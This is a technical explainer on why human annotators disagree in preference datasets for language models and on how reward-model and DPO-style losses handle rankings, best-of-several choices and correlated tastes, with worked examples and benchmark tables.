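Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels behind two datasets that had been public only in combined form. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of both responses in each of 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

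Random error alone could produce a figure like 39%. Suppose all annotators agree about which response is better, but each independently marks the wrong one 12% of the time. Four annotators will then split on 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴). Near-ties are a poor explanation for the pairs where some annotators significantly prefer one response and others significantly prefer the other. Those pairs suggest real differences in taste or serious mistakes.

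The researchers read samples of the pairs of responses that people disagreed on and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
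| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Many of the causes fit this conclusion. For example, someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift could reasonably want the 53-word answer or the 356-word one. But a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. The analysis also relies on reading the pairs rather than asking the same annotators again, so it makes lasting differences in taste plausible but doesn't establish them.

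The study also tested whether reward models give two responses closer scores when annotators are divided over which is better, as one would hope. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. They measured performance with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a smaller score gap to a random divided pair than to a random pair on which annotators agree. Guessing gets 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority votes or on every annotator's label. Two larger published reward models got 0.40 and 0.49.

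In principle, a Bradley–Terry model can represent a pair on which annotators are evenly divided by giving both responses the same score, but it would do the same for two responses that everyone considers equally good. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's score. These reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and were just as accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred. Some disagreement is therefore predictable from the text. This is evidence against errors being equally likely on all pairs, though annotators may make more mistakes on harder pairs.

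### Differences between people and countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses at once, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Almost everyone thought it important that a model be factual, but opinions on whether it should reflect their own values spanned the whole scale and averaged 54 out of 100.

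The models' popularity varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy. Regions could also differ partly because people there asked about different things. Zephyr 7B, for example, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones. But the researchers also found groups of people who wrote nearly identical prompts, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. They report that preferences still differed when the prompt was the same, which makes differences in taste more likely.

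In the US sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others chosen at random. The researchers take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone, but a population with identical tastes could produce the same number. Under multinomial logit, a response that scores 0.9 above three equal rivals gets 45% of the choices.

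*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, held in September 2025 with 530 of the same participants, from 52 countries. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and a second was the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third also learned a separate set of inputs for each person from that person's own ratings. The fourth got a written description of the user in its prompt.

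| Model | Share of first-response choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

After full conversations, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than ordinary Llama on a 100-point scale, and individual training added only 1.5 more. Most of the gain therefore came from tastes that people share, such as a taste for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The small gain from individual training is evidence against large differences in taste, but it is not strong, because PRISM has a median of only 19 comparisons per person, which is little to learn someone's preferences from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that if people returned to the same topics as before, the pooled model may already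 have adapted to them.

PRISM-X also shows how consistent people are with themselves. When participants were shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their judgements of particular conversations were less consistent. They rated and ranked the same four conversations in one session, but the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which means that about 78% of pairs came out in the same order, ignoring ties.

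Lasting differences between people can't explain why one person orders the same responses differently within minutes. The remaining explanations are random error, near-ties, or differences between rating and ranking. If ratings and rankings each put a pair in the wrong order independently and equally often, 78% agreement implies an error rate of about 12%. At that rate, four annotators with identical tastes would split on 40% of pairs. The tasks differ too much to conclude that all of MultiPref's disagreement is noise, but noise of that size is realistic.

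To study differences within countries, Meta researchers Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four deliberately chosen responses. One response was balanced, two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, such as secular against traditional, and the fourth was Llama's default answer. In all five countries, people's average positions were spread widely around the middle, but English answers from 21 language models clustered at the secular and individualist end and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

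Some of the spread between people would appear even if they chose at random. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person saw about seven on each of the two main dimensions. If the three value-based answers are scored 0, ½ and 1, random choosers' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Only variation beyond that is evidence of lasting differences between people. Checking whether each person's average on half the prompts predicts their average on the other half would help to measure those differences.

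The more secure finding is that responses produced independently often leave out some values. When a model produced four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. People can't express a disagreement if none of the responses differ in the relevant way, so existing datasets may understate how much tastes differ, even if every annotator answers without error.

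The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators chose the best of four responses at a time, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

### Does the rest of the menu change the odds?

Under Luce's independence condition, the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are available. *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) reports how often this condition failed in statistical tests on a variety of choice datasets. The paper predates today's chatbots, so it doesn't show how often the condition fails for AI responses.

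Testing the condition in full takes a very large amount of data. It could fail on any menu, and there are 1,013 possible menus of two or more from ten responses, and over a million from twenty. For any general test to be reliable in the worst case, the number of choices must grow exponentially with the number of responses. A dataset can therefore pass the tests researchers have tried and still violate the condition elsewhere.

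Testing for one suspected failure takes much less data. In the earlier example, A beats B by 60 to 40, but the shares become 60/20/20 when a near-copy of B is added. Among people who choose A or B, A's share rises from 60% to 75%. If 150 random annotators saw the pair and another 190 saw all three responses, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect this change about 80% of the time. In a large dataset, even a trivial departure can be statistically significant, so the size of the change matters too. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) develops a method for estimating it.

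A failure of the condition doesn't prove that anyone's preferences depend on the menu. A population with fixed but different tastes can violate it, as mixtures of logits do. Another possible cause is how people came to see each menu. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) study this problem in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. Suppose half of users prefer detailed answers to short ones by 4 to 1, and the other half prefer short ones by 4 to 1. If a system shows a third option only to the first half, the odds of choosing a detailed answer over a short one will be 4 to 1 on the three-way menu and 1 to 4 on the pair, even though the third option didn't change anyone's preference between the two.

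This problem can arise in data on AI responses. After the first turn in PRISM, participants saw two responses from whichever model they had rated highest, so their tastes helped determine what they compared next. Assigning menus at random avoids the problem. PRISM-X randomised the positions of its four models but always showed all four, so we can't use its data to test whether the odds between two models would change if another were missing. Position had a small effect, as participants ranked the model in the last position best 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

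There is little direct evidence of menu effects in people's judgements of AI responses. Research cited in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that in other settings, near-duplicates, similar options and clearly inferior decoys all change the ratios in which people choose the other options. It is reasonable to expect some of these effects with chatbot answers too, but their size is unknown.

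### Cycles in human and AI judgements

A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has intransitive preferences. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using such cycles to measure an annotator's consistency, if they apply the same criterion throughout. Unlike a repeat test, this doesn't require asking anyone the same question twice. But cycles also arise by accident, so an observed cycle rate means little without an estimate of the error rate. If someone has a consistent ranking and gets each comparison wrong independently with probability $e$, the chance of a cycle among three responses is $e(1-e)$. That is 9% when $e$ is 10%, and 25% if the responses are tied and the person picks at random.

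There is very little evidence on how often people's judgements of AI text form cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building preference data for reward models, calls human preferences "often intransitive", but it associates cycles with near-ties and inconsistent labels on similar responses, so they may not reflect settled preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests reward models on a dataset of cyclic preferences, but the researchers constructed the cycles by switching criteria. For example, one response might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. Such cycles can appear even if no annotator's own choices were cyclic.

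The closest comparison with human judgements of text may be the joke ratings described earlier, where majority cycles were very rare. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, by contrast, Lee and Chen (2025) estimate that more than 70% of player triples in the game *StarCraft II* violate a transitivity condition, though this condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. Players can choose strategies that counter particular opponents, but it's hard to see why chatbot responses would counter one another in the same way.

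AI judges are easier to test. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges produced more cycles when they reasoned step by step before comparing pairs, even though the reasoning made them more accurate. Cycles aren't necessarily random mistakes, because they can also come from a mixture of consistent orderings inside one language model.

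These rates are weak evidence about people, because AI judges have different biases. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant and hold the conversations. It ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last 7%, a far larger position effect than in the human participants. AI judges can also hide human disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. If developers replaced human labels with such verdicts, the disagreement would largely disappear from the data.

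### What one anonymous label per pair can't show

HH, Anthropic's widely used public dataset from 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. The data don't show who made which choice, and only one annotator judged each prompt, so we can't observe two people disagreeing about the same pair. A reward model can infer disagreement only from conflicting choices on similar prompts, but differences between the prompts or responses may explain the conflict.

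More anonymous labels for each pair would show how people split but not why. As explained earlier, telling noise in each person's answers from fixed differences between people requires repeated answers from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split could also come from people with no preference who were forced to choose, and that identifying them requires an option to call a tie or abstain. Detecting a menu effect requires showing the same responses on different, randomly assigned menus, because neither repeated questions nor a tie option would reveal it.

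Developers sometimes discard information they have about disagreement. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, and Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce several labels to a majority vote before training. Community Alignment keeps individual choices and has many prompts with ten or more annotators, so researchers can see how a group divides and follow one person across prompts. But its annotators always chose from four responses, so the dataset doesn't show which response they would have picked if offered only two of the four.

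## How is a model trained on rankings and best-of-several choices?

OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt to produce training data for InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, say they chose this format to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The developers trained the reward model on all these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

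### Why the pairs in a ranking are not independent

If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, we already know that A ranks above C. Three separate comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, but a ranking of three responses has only six. Longer rankings are more redundant. If all the responses are equally good, the 10 pairs in a ranking of five give as much information about the scores as 5 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine give as much as about 11.

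OpenAI's developers first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response appears in $K-1$ pairs, so with nine responses the model could update on the same text eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs for a prompt together in one training step and averaging their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{y_w \succ y_l} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

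This also takes less compute, because the model processes each response once instead of once for every pair that includes it. Lambert adds that averaging stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The alternative is to treat the whole ranking as a single observation. The Plackett–Luce model builds this ranking from successive logit choices. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes an equivalent process that shows why we can multiply the probabilities of these choices.

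Imagine that each response arrives after a random waiting time, and that the order of arrival is the ranking. The waiting time for $y$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $e^{-r(y)}$, so responses with higher scores tend to arrive sooner. (If $U(y)$ is the score plus Gumbel noise, $e^{-U(y)}$ has exactly this distribution.) The chance that $y$ arrives first is $e^{r(y)}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses. Exponential waiting times have no memory, meaning that the time already spent waiting tells us nothing about the time left. Once the first response has arrived, the race among the others starts afresh, and therefore

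$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that A comes first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 66.5%. The chance that B then beats C is $e/(e+1)$, or 73.1%. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C therefore has probability 48.6%, and it adds $-\log 0.486 = 0.72$ to the loss. The reverse ranking has probability 2.4%.

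Three of the six rankings put A above B, with probabilities of 48.6%, 17.9% and 6.6%. These add up to 73.1%, the probability Bradley–Terry gives for a score gap of 1. Each pair taken alone follows Bradley–Terry with the same scores, so splitting rankings into pairs can recover the right scores.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that annotators follow Plackett–Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that fitting the whole ranking and splitting it into pairs both converge to the true reward as the data grow, but that fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with a smaller variance in large samples. The gain is modest. When the responses are equally good and each has a separate score, splitting needs about 4% more rankings to reach the same accuracy with three responses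 per ranking, 9% more with five and 14% more with nine.

Zhu and colleagues also show that good estimates of the reward don't guarantee a good policy. In an example with four responses, a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward does worse than the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however much data there is. They address this by lowering the estimates for responses that rarely appear in the data, and they think the KL penalty in RLHF serves a similar purpose.

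Some ways of splitting a ranking into pairs give the wrong scores even with unlimited data. Khetan and Oh describe a rule, proved by other researchers, that avoids this. If we compare the response in a given position with any response below it, we must compare it with every response below it. Tang and Feng report that many academic studies break this rule by having a reward model score several responses and keeping only the best and the worst. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the rankings follow Plackett–Luce, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to best-and-worst pairs would put A 1.81 above B and B 1.19 above C, when both gaps should be 1.

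### Rankings don't remove Luce's condition

Zhu and colleagues' result depends on annotators following Plackett–Luce. Every choice in that model is a multinomial logit choice, so the model always satisfies Luce's independence condition. Fitting it to richer data can change the scores, but the condition still holds.

In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank A above both B and its near-copy B′, and the other 40% rank it below both. Fitting the logit model to full rankings gives a third set of predictions, different from those for pairs and three-way choices:

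| Data used for the fit | A's predicted share against B | A's predicted share of first choices among all three |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 60% | 43% |
| Best-of-three choices | 75% | 60% |
| Full rankings | 55% | 38% |
| True share | 60% | 60% |

Full rankings contain the most information, but here they give the worst predictions of A's share of first choices. With four versions of B instead of two, the Plackett–Luce fit gives A a lower score than each version of B, although 60% of annotators rank A first. This happens because the fit counts a ranking with A first as one choice for A, but a ranking with A last as four choices against it. Splitting the same rankings into pairs gives A a higher score than each version of B, because A beats each one by 60 to 40.

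Fitting whole rankings is therefore more fragile in this case. It saves a few percent of the data if the model is right, but it can reverse a majority preference if the model is wrong in this way. Three-way choices contain information about correlated tastes that pairs lack, but a model with independent Gumbel noise has no parameter to represent it.

### Turning other choice models into training losses

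Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), presented at ICLR in 2026, is a framework for training with different choice models. Like DPO, it takes its rewards from the policy, with $r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It works with any choice model whose probabilities depend on the prompt and the responses only through the rewards, and whose likelihood is simple enough to train on. The loss is the negative log-probability that the choice model assigns to the annotator's choice, with $r_\pi$ as the rewards. Using Bradley–Terry gives DPO. Using Plackett–Luce gives a version of DPO for full rankings, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels at every stage of the ranking, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) explains.

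If annotators only name the best response in a set $S$, the logit loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r_\pi(x,y_w)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r_\pi(x,y)}}\right].$$

Suppose the policy's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator chooses B, which the model gave a 24.5% chance. The training step raises the log-probability of B with weight 0.755, and lowers those of A and C with weights 0.665 and 0.090. Most of the downward weight falls on A, which the policy had ranked above the annotator's choice. For a top-two choice, the loss adds a second term for picking the runner-up from the remaining responses.

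**Mallows-RMJ** is the other model that Tang and Feng try. They had introduced it in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022). Most Mallows models have no simple formula for the choice from an arbitrary set, but this one measures distance from the central ranking with the "reverse major index", which gives

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(y,S)}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{|S|-1}},$$

where $d(y,S)$ is the number of responses in $S$ that the central ranking puts above $y$. With $\phi = 0.5$, annotators choose the best of three responses 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. In any pair, they choose the better response 67% of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better. Like the Mallows model described earlier, it violates Luce's condition but assumes one central ranking for everybody.

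In RCPO, the policy's rewards determine the central ranking. The loss then counts how many responses in the set have a higher reward than the one the annotator chose, and multiplies the count by $-\log \phi(x)$. A tiny change in the policy usually leaves this count unchanged, so it gives training no direction to follow. Tang and Feng therefore replace each step in the count with a smooth curve:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \phi(x) \sum_{y \in S,\; y \neq y_w} \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y) - r_\pi(x,y_w)\big)\right].$$

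After this change, the size of the reward gap matters again, but differently than in DPO. If the policy's reward is 4 points higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The smoothed Mallows loss gives it a weight of only 0.018, compared with 0.25 when the rewards are equal, both before multiplying by $-\log \phi(x)$. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect. This protects against careless mistakes, but it would also reduce the influence of annotators with unusual and settled tastes.

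### Estimating how much people disagree about a prompt

The factor $-\log \phi(x)$ gives more weight to prompts on which people should agree. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *MallowsPO* to treat a question such as "What is the capital of Kentucky?" differently from one about how to get over a fear. One version of their method multiplies the reward gap in the DPO loss by $-2\log \phi(x)$. If the reward gap is 1, the predicted share of annotators who prefer the better response is 88% when this factor is 2 and 62% when it is 0.5. Chen and colleagues show that this version is equivalent to DPO with a separate KL weight for each prompt.

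$\phi(x)$ is estimated from the language model's uncertainty about the next word as it goes through the two responses, not from annotators' disagreement. This estimate tracked the true value in a simulation, but uncertainty about words is a doubtful measure of disagreement between people. The model may be uncertain because there are many ways to phrase an answer that everyone accepts, and it could be confident about an answer that divides people.

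The gains on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, were small. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, Chen and colleagues' method raised DPO's win rate, adjusted for response length, from 42.6% to 43.1%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Adding the same factor to SimPO raised its win rate from 50.0% to 51.9%. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and needs no reference policy. The researchers say they have not yet explained why the method helps.

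### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tang and Feng generated five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. They then trained the same Llama model with different losses. For ordinary DPO, they kept only the best and worst responses to each prompt.

They tested the results on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical prompts, and AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. On both, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The main judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers repeated the Arena-Hard test with GPT-5-mini. All figures are win rates in percent:

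| Training method | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6 | 20.9 | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| DPO, best and worst | 32.6 | 25.9 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| DPO, all implied pairs | 29.6 | not reported | 33.0 | 38.5 |
| SimPO | 33.5 | 27.2 | 44.2 | 38.8 |
| Logit, best of five | 35.6 | 25.1 | 41.3 | 48.1 |
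| Logit, top two of five | 35.8 | 24.9 | 40.1 | 47.7 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 36.5 | 27.4 | 39.3 | 48.7 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 36.3 | 25.4 | 39.2 | 51.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 37.2 | 25.8 | 42.0 | 53.0 |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Mallows-RMJ trained on top-two choices beats DPO by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. It still leads by 3.9 points when trained on only the best and worst responses, as DPO is, so most of its advantage comes from the loss rather than the richer feedback. The logit model benefits more from training on all five responses. It scores 35.6% with best-of-five choices, against 32.6% for DPO, but the two 95% intervals overlap.

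Response length may explain some of the improvement. On AlpacaEval, Mallows-RMJ on top-two choices beats DPO by almost 13 points before adjusting for length but by less than 1 point afterward, and SimPO has the highest adjusted score. The results also depend on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judges Arena-Hard, Mallows-RMJ on top-two choices matches DPO, the logit model on the same choices scores slightly lower, and Mallows-RMJ on best and worst responses scores highest.

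DPO did surprisingly poorly when trained on all implied pairs. The top two of five responses imply seven pairs, and splitting the ranking this way follows the rule that Khetan and Oh describe, unlike keeping only the best and worst. A plausible explanation is the overfitting that InstructGPT's developers ran into. Training on all the pairs took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for top-two choices and 1.5 for ordinary DPO, which suggests that the program processed each pair separately. If so, the result is evidence against reusing the same responses many times, not against splitting rankings in general.

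The researchers also varied the number of responses in the set and how many of them the ranking covered, using Mallows-RMJ:

| Feedback | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 36.3 | 40.3 |
| Top two of three | 36.9 | 39.6 |
| Best of five | 36.3 | 39.2 |
| Top two of five | 37.2 | 42.0 |
| Top three of five | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| Full ranking of five | 37.4 | 39.9 |

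Tang and Feng conclude that a short ranking of a fairly small set works best, because people find it hard to order the weaker responses. This is reasonable advice for collecting human data, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at once. But Tang and Feng's experiment used no human rankings, and its Arena-Hard scores all lie within 1.4 points of each other, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points.

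The gains are also less consistent on other models. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ on top-two choices beat DPO by 1 point on Arena-Hard but lost to it by 2.4 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. On Mistral-7B, it beat DPO by 6.3 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, but SimPO did better on Arena-Hard.

### What rankings from a reward model can tell us

The Skywork model gives each response one score, so sorting the scores always produces a consistent ranking. The training data therefore contain no disagreement between annotators, no cycles and no preferences that change with the menu. If one loss works better than another on such data, we can learn something about training, but not which choice model describes people better. We can't learn that from the evaluation either, because the judges were also language models.

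The same limitation applies to a newer method in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026), which uses no choice model. It trains the policy to separate responses that tend to rank high from those that tend to rank low, giving more weight to comparisons between distant ranks. The best versions outperformed both Plackett–Luce DPO and Tang and Feng's Mallows method on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the rankings again came from a Skywork reward model, and the researchers kept only those with clear gaps between neighbouring scores. Their theory also assumes that a single utility function determines the order of the responses to each prompt, which removes most of the difficult cases.

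*MoPLEx* (Li and Wang, 2026) handles disagreement among annotators by fitting a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to their rankings, with one model for each type of preference. Its algorithm alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting the scores for each type. Compared with a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, it improved the accuracy of grouping annotators by an average of 43.7% and of predicting rankings by 15.2%.

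## Can correlated tastes be learned from pairs, or does it take three responses at once?

Suppose two populations of annotators judge the same three responses, a, b and c. In the first population, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c and the other half rank c ≻ b ≻ a.

| Menu | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
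| b, c | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| a, c | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| a, b, c | 33 / 33 / 33 | 50 / 0 / 50 |

If each annotator compares one pair, the two populations produce the same data however many annotators there are. If each annotator instead chooses from all three responses, a dozen annotators are usually enough to tell the populations apart, because the chance that none of twelve people from the first population would choose b is less than 1%.

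The difference matters for predicting what someone will like. In the second population, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, but only a third of those who prefer a to b in the first population do. It also matters to a developer who can show users two responses, because offering a and c gives everyone in the second population their favourite, but only two-thirds of the first.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that correlated probit, in which utilities follow a joint normal distribution, has the same problem with pairs, and that three-way choices solve it.

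### What pairs leave undetermined

Some features of the utilities can't affect choices. Adding 5 to all of one annotator's utilities doesn't change that annotator's ranking, and doubling everyone's utilities doesn't change any ranking. The researchers therefore subtract each annotator's average utility and fix the overall scale. The means $m$ then sum to zero, each row of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ sums to zero, and the variances sum to $n$, the number of responses. The correlation between two responses now depends on the other responses on the list. For example, three responses with independent utilities of equal variance end up with pairwise correlations of −0.5.

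The probit formula for pairs given earlier can be written as $P(a \succ b) = \Phi\big((m_a - m_b)/d_{ab}\big)$, where $d_{ab}$ is the standard deviation across annotators of the difference between the two utilities. When the means are equal, every pair therefore splits 50/50, whatever the covariances are. More generally, the theorem states that for any three or more responses and any parameters, infinitely many other parameter sets give the same pairwise probabilities.

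Counting parameters and pairwise shares makes the general result plausible. Three responses give three pairwise shares, but the model has four free parameters. With $n$ responses, the model has $n-2$ more free parameters than there are pairwise shares.

When the means differ, we can change the gap between two of them and keep the pairwise shares the same by rescaling the standard deviation of the difference in utilities by the same factor. For example, if a, b and c have independent utilities with a variance of 1 and means of 1, 0.5 and 0, we can raise the mean of b to 0.6. To keep the shares the same, the standard deviation $d_{ab}$ must fall from 1.41 to 1.13 and $d_{bc}$ must rise from 1.41 to 1.70. We can get both values by choosing the right covariances.

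| | Independent utilities | Adjusted means and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 64% | 64% |
| b beats c | 64% | 64% |
| a beats c | 76% | 76% |
| Best of three (a / b / c) | 55 / 30 / 15 | 50 / 31 / 19 |

### How three-way choices reveal the covariances

The proof that three-way choices are enough starts with three responses. If we subtract an annotator's average utility from each of their three utilities, two numbers describe the result, so each annotator is a point in a plane. Each pair of responses ties along a line through the origin. The three lines cut the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking, and the share of annotators who hold a ranking is the share of points in its sector.

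Best-of-three choices don't give the six shares directly, but combining them with pairs does:

$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = P(b \succ c) - P(b \text{ is best of the three}).$$

In the opening example, this gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for the first population and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 for the second. With only three responses, best-of-three choices alone are not enough, because they provide two independent shares and there are four parameters. The proof requires either full rankings of three or best-of-three choices together with pairs.

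The points form a normally distributed cloud, usually elliptical. We can stretch the plane until the cloud is round, which changes the angles between the lines. If the means are equal, the round cloud is centred where the lines meet, so a sector's share of annotators is its angle divided by 360 degrees.

These are the angles of a triangle with the three responses at its corners, where the length of each side is the standard deviation $d$ of the difference between the utilities of the two responses it joins. If the mean utilities are equal, the angle at each corner is 180 degrees minus 360 degrees times that response's best-of-three share.

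| Best-of-three shares (a / b / c) | Angles | What the triangle looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 60°, 60°, 60° | All sides are equal |
| 27.5 / 45 / 27.5 | 81°, 18°, 81° | a and c are close together, like near-copies |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 0°, 180°, 0° | b lies on the line between a and c |

The bottom row is the second population from the opening example. It is a limiting case because the theorem requires the cloud to have some width in every direction, so that every ranking has positive probability.

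If the means differ, the cloud's centre is no longer at the point where the lines meet. Each pairwise share then gives the centre's distance from one of the lines. A 76% share, for example, puts it 0.71 standard deviations away. The researchers prove that, for fixed distances to two lines, the share of annotators in the region between the lines rises steadily with the angle between them, so only one angle can match the observed share.

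Knowing the angles gives the shape of the triangle but not its size. This is all we need for three responses, since the scale of utility is arbitrary. With more responses, each set of three gives its own triangle, and all of them must be drawn to the same scale. The triangles for {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} share the side between a and b, so fixing the length of that side in one triangle fixes the size of the other. Continuing in this way gives every distance, and the normalisation turns the distances into variances and covariances:

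$$\Sigma_{aa} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} d_{az}^2 - 1, \qquad \Sigma_{ab} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Sigma_{aa} + \Sigma_{bb} - d_{ab}^2\big).$$

The gap between two means is then the distance between the responses multiplied by $\Phi^{-1}$ of the pairwise share.

### The amount of data

Exact shares would require infinitely many annotators. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every mean and covariance to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

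$$N \ge C\, n^2\, \varepsilon^{-2}\, \gamma^{-24}\, \log(n/\delta)\, \log^6\!\big(n/(\gamma\varepsilon)\big)$$

rankings of three responses. $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of responses requires four times as much data, and so does halving the error.

For 100 responses, the algorithm needs at most 9,800 of the 161,700 possible sets of three. It chooses them so that a short chain of triangles connects any two distances, because errors accumulate along the chain.

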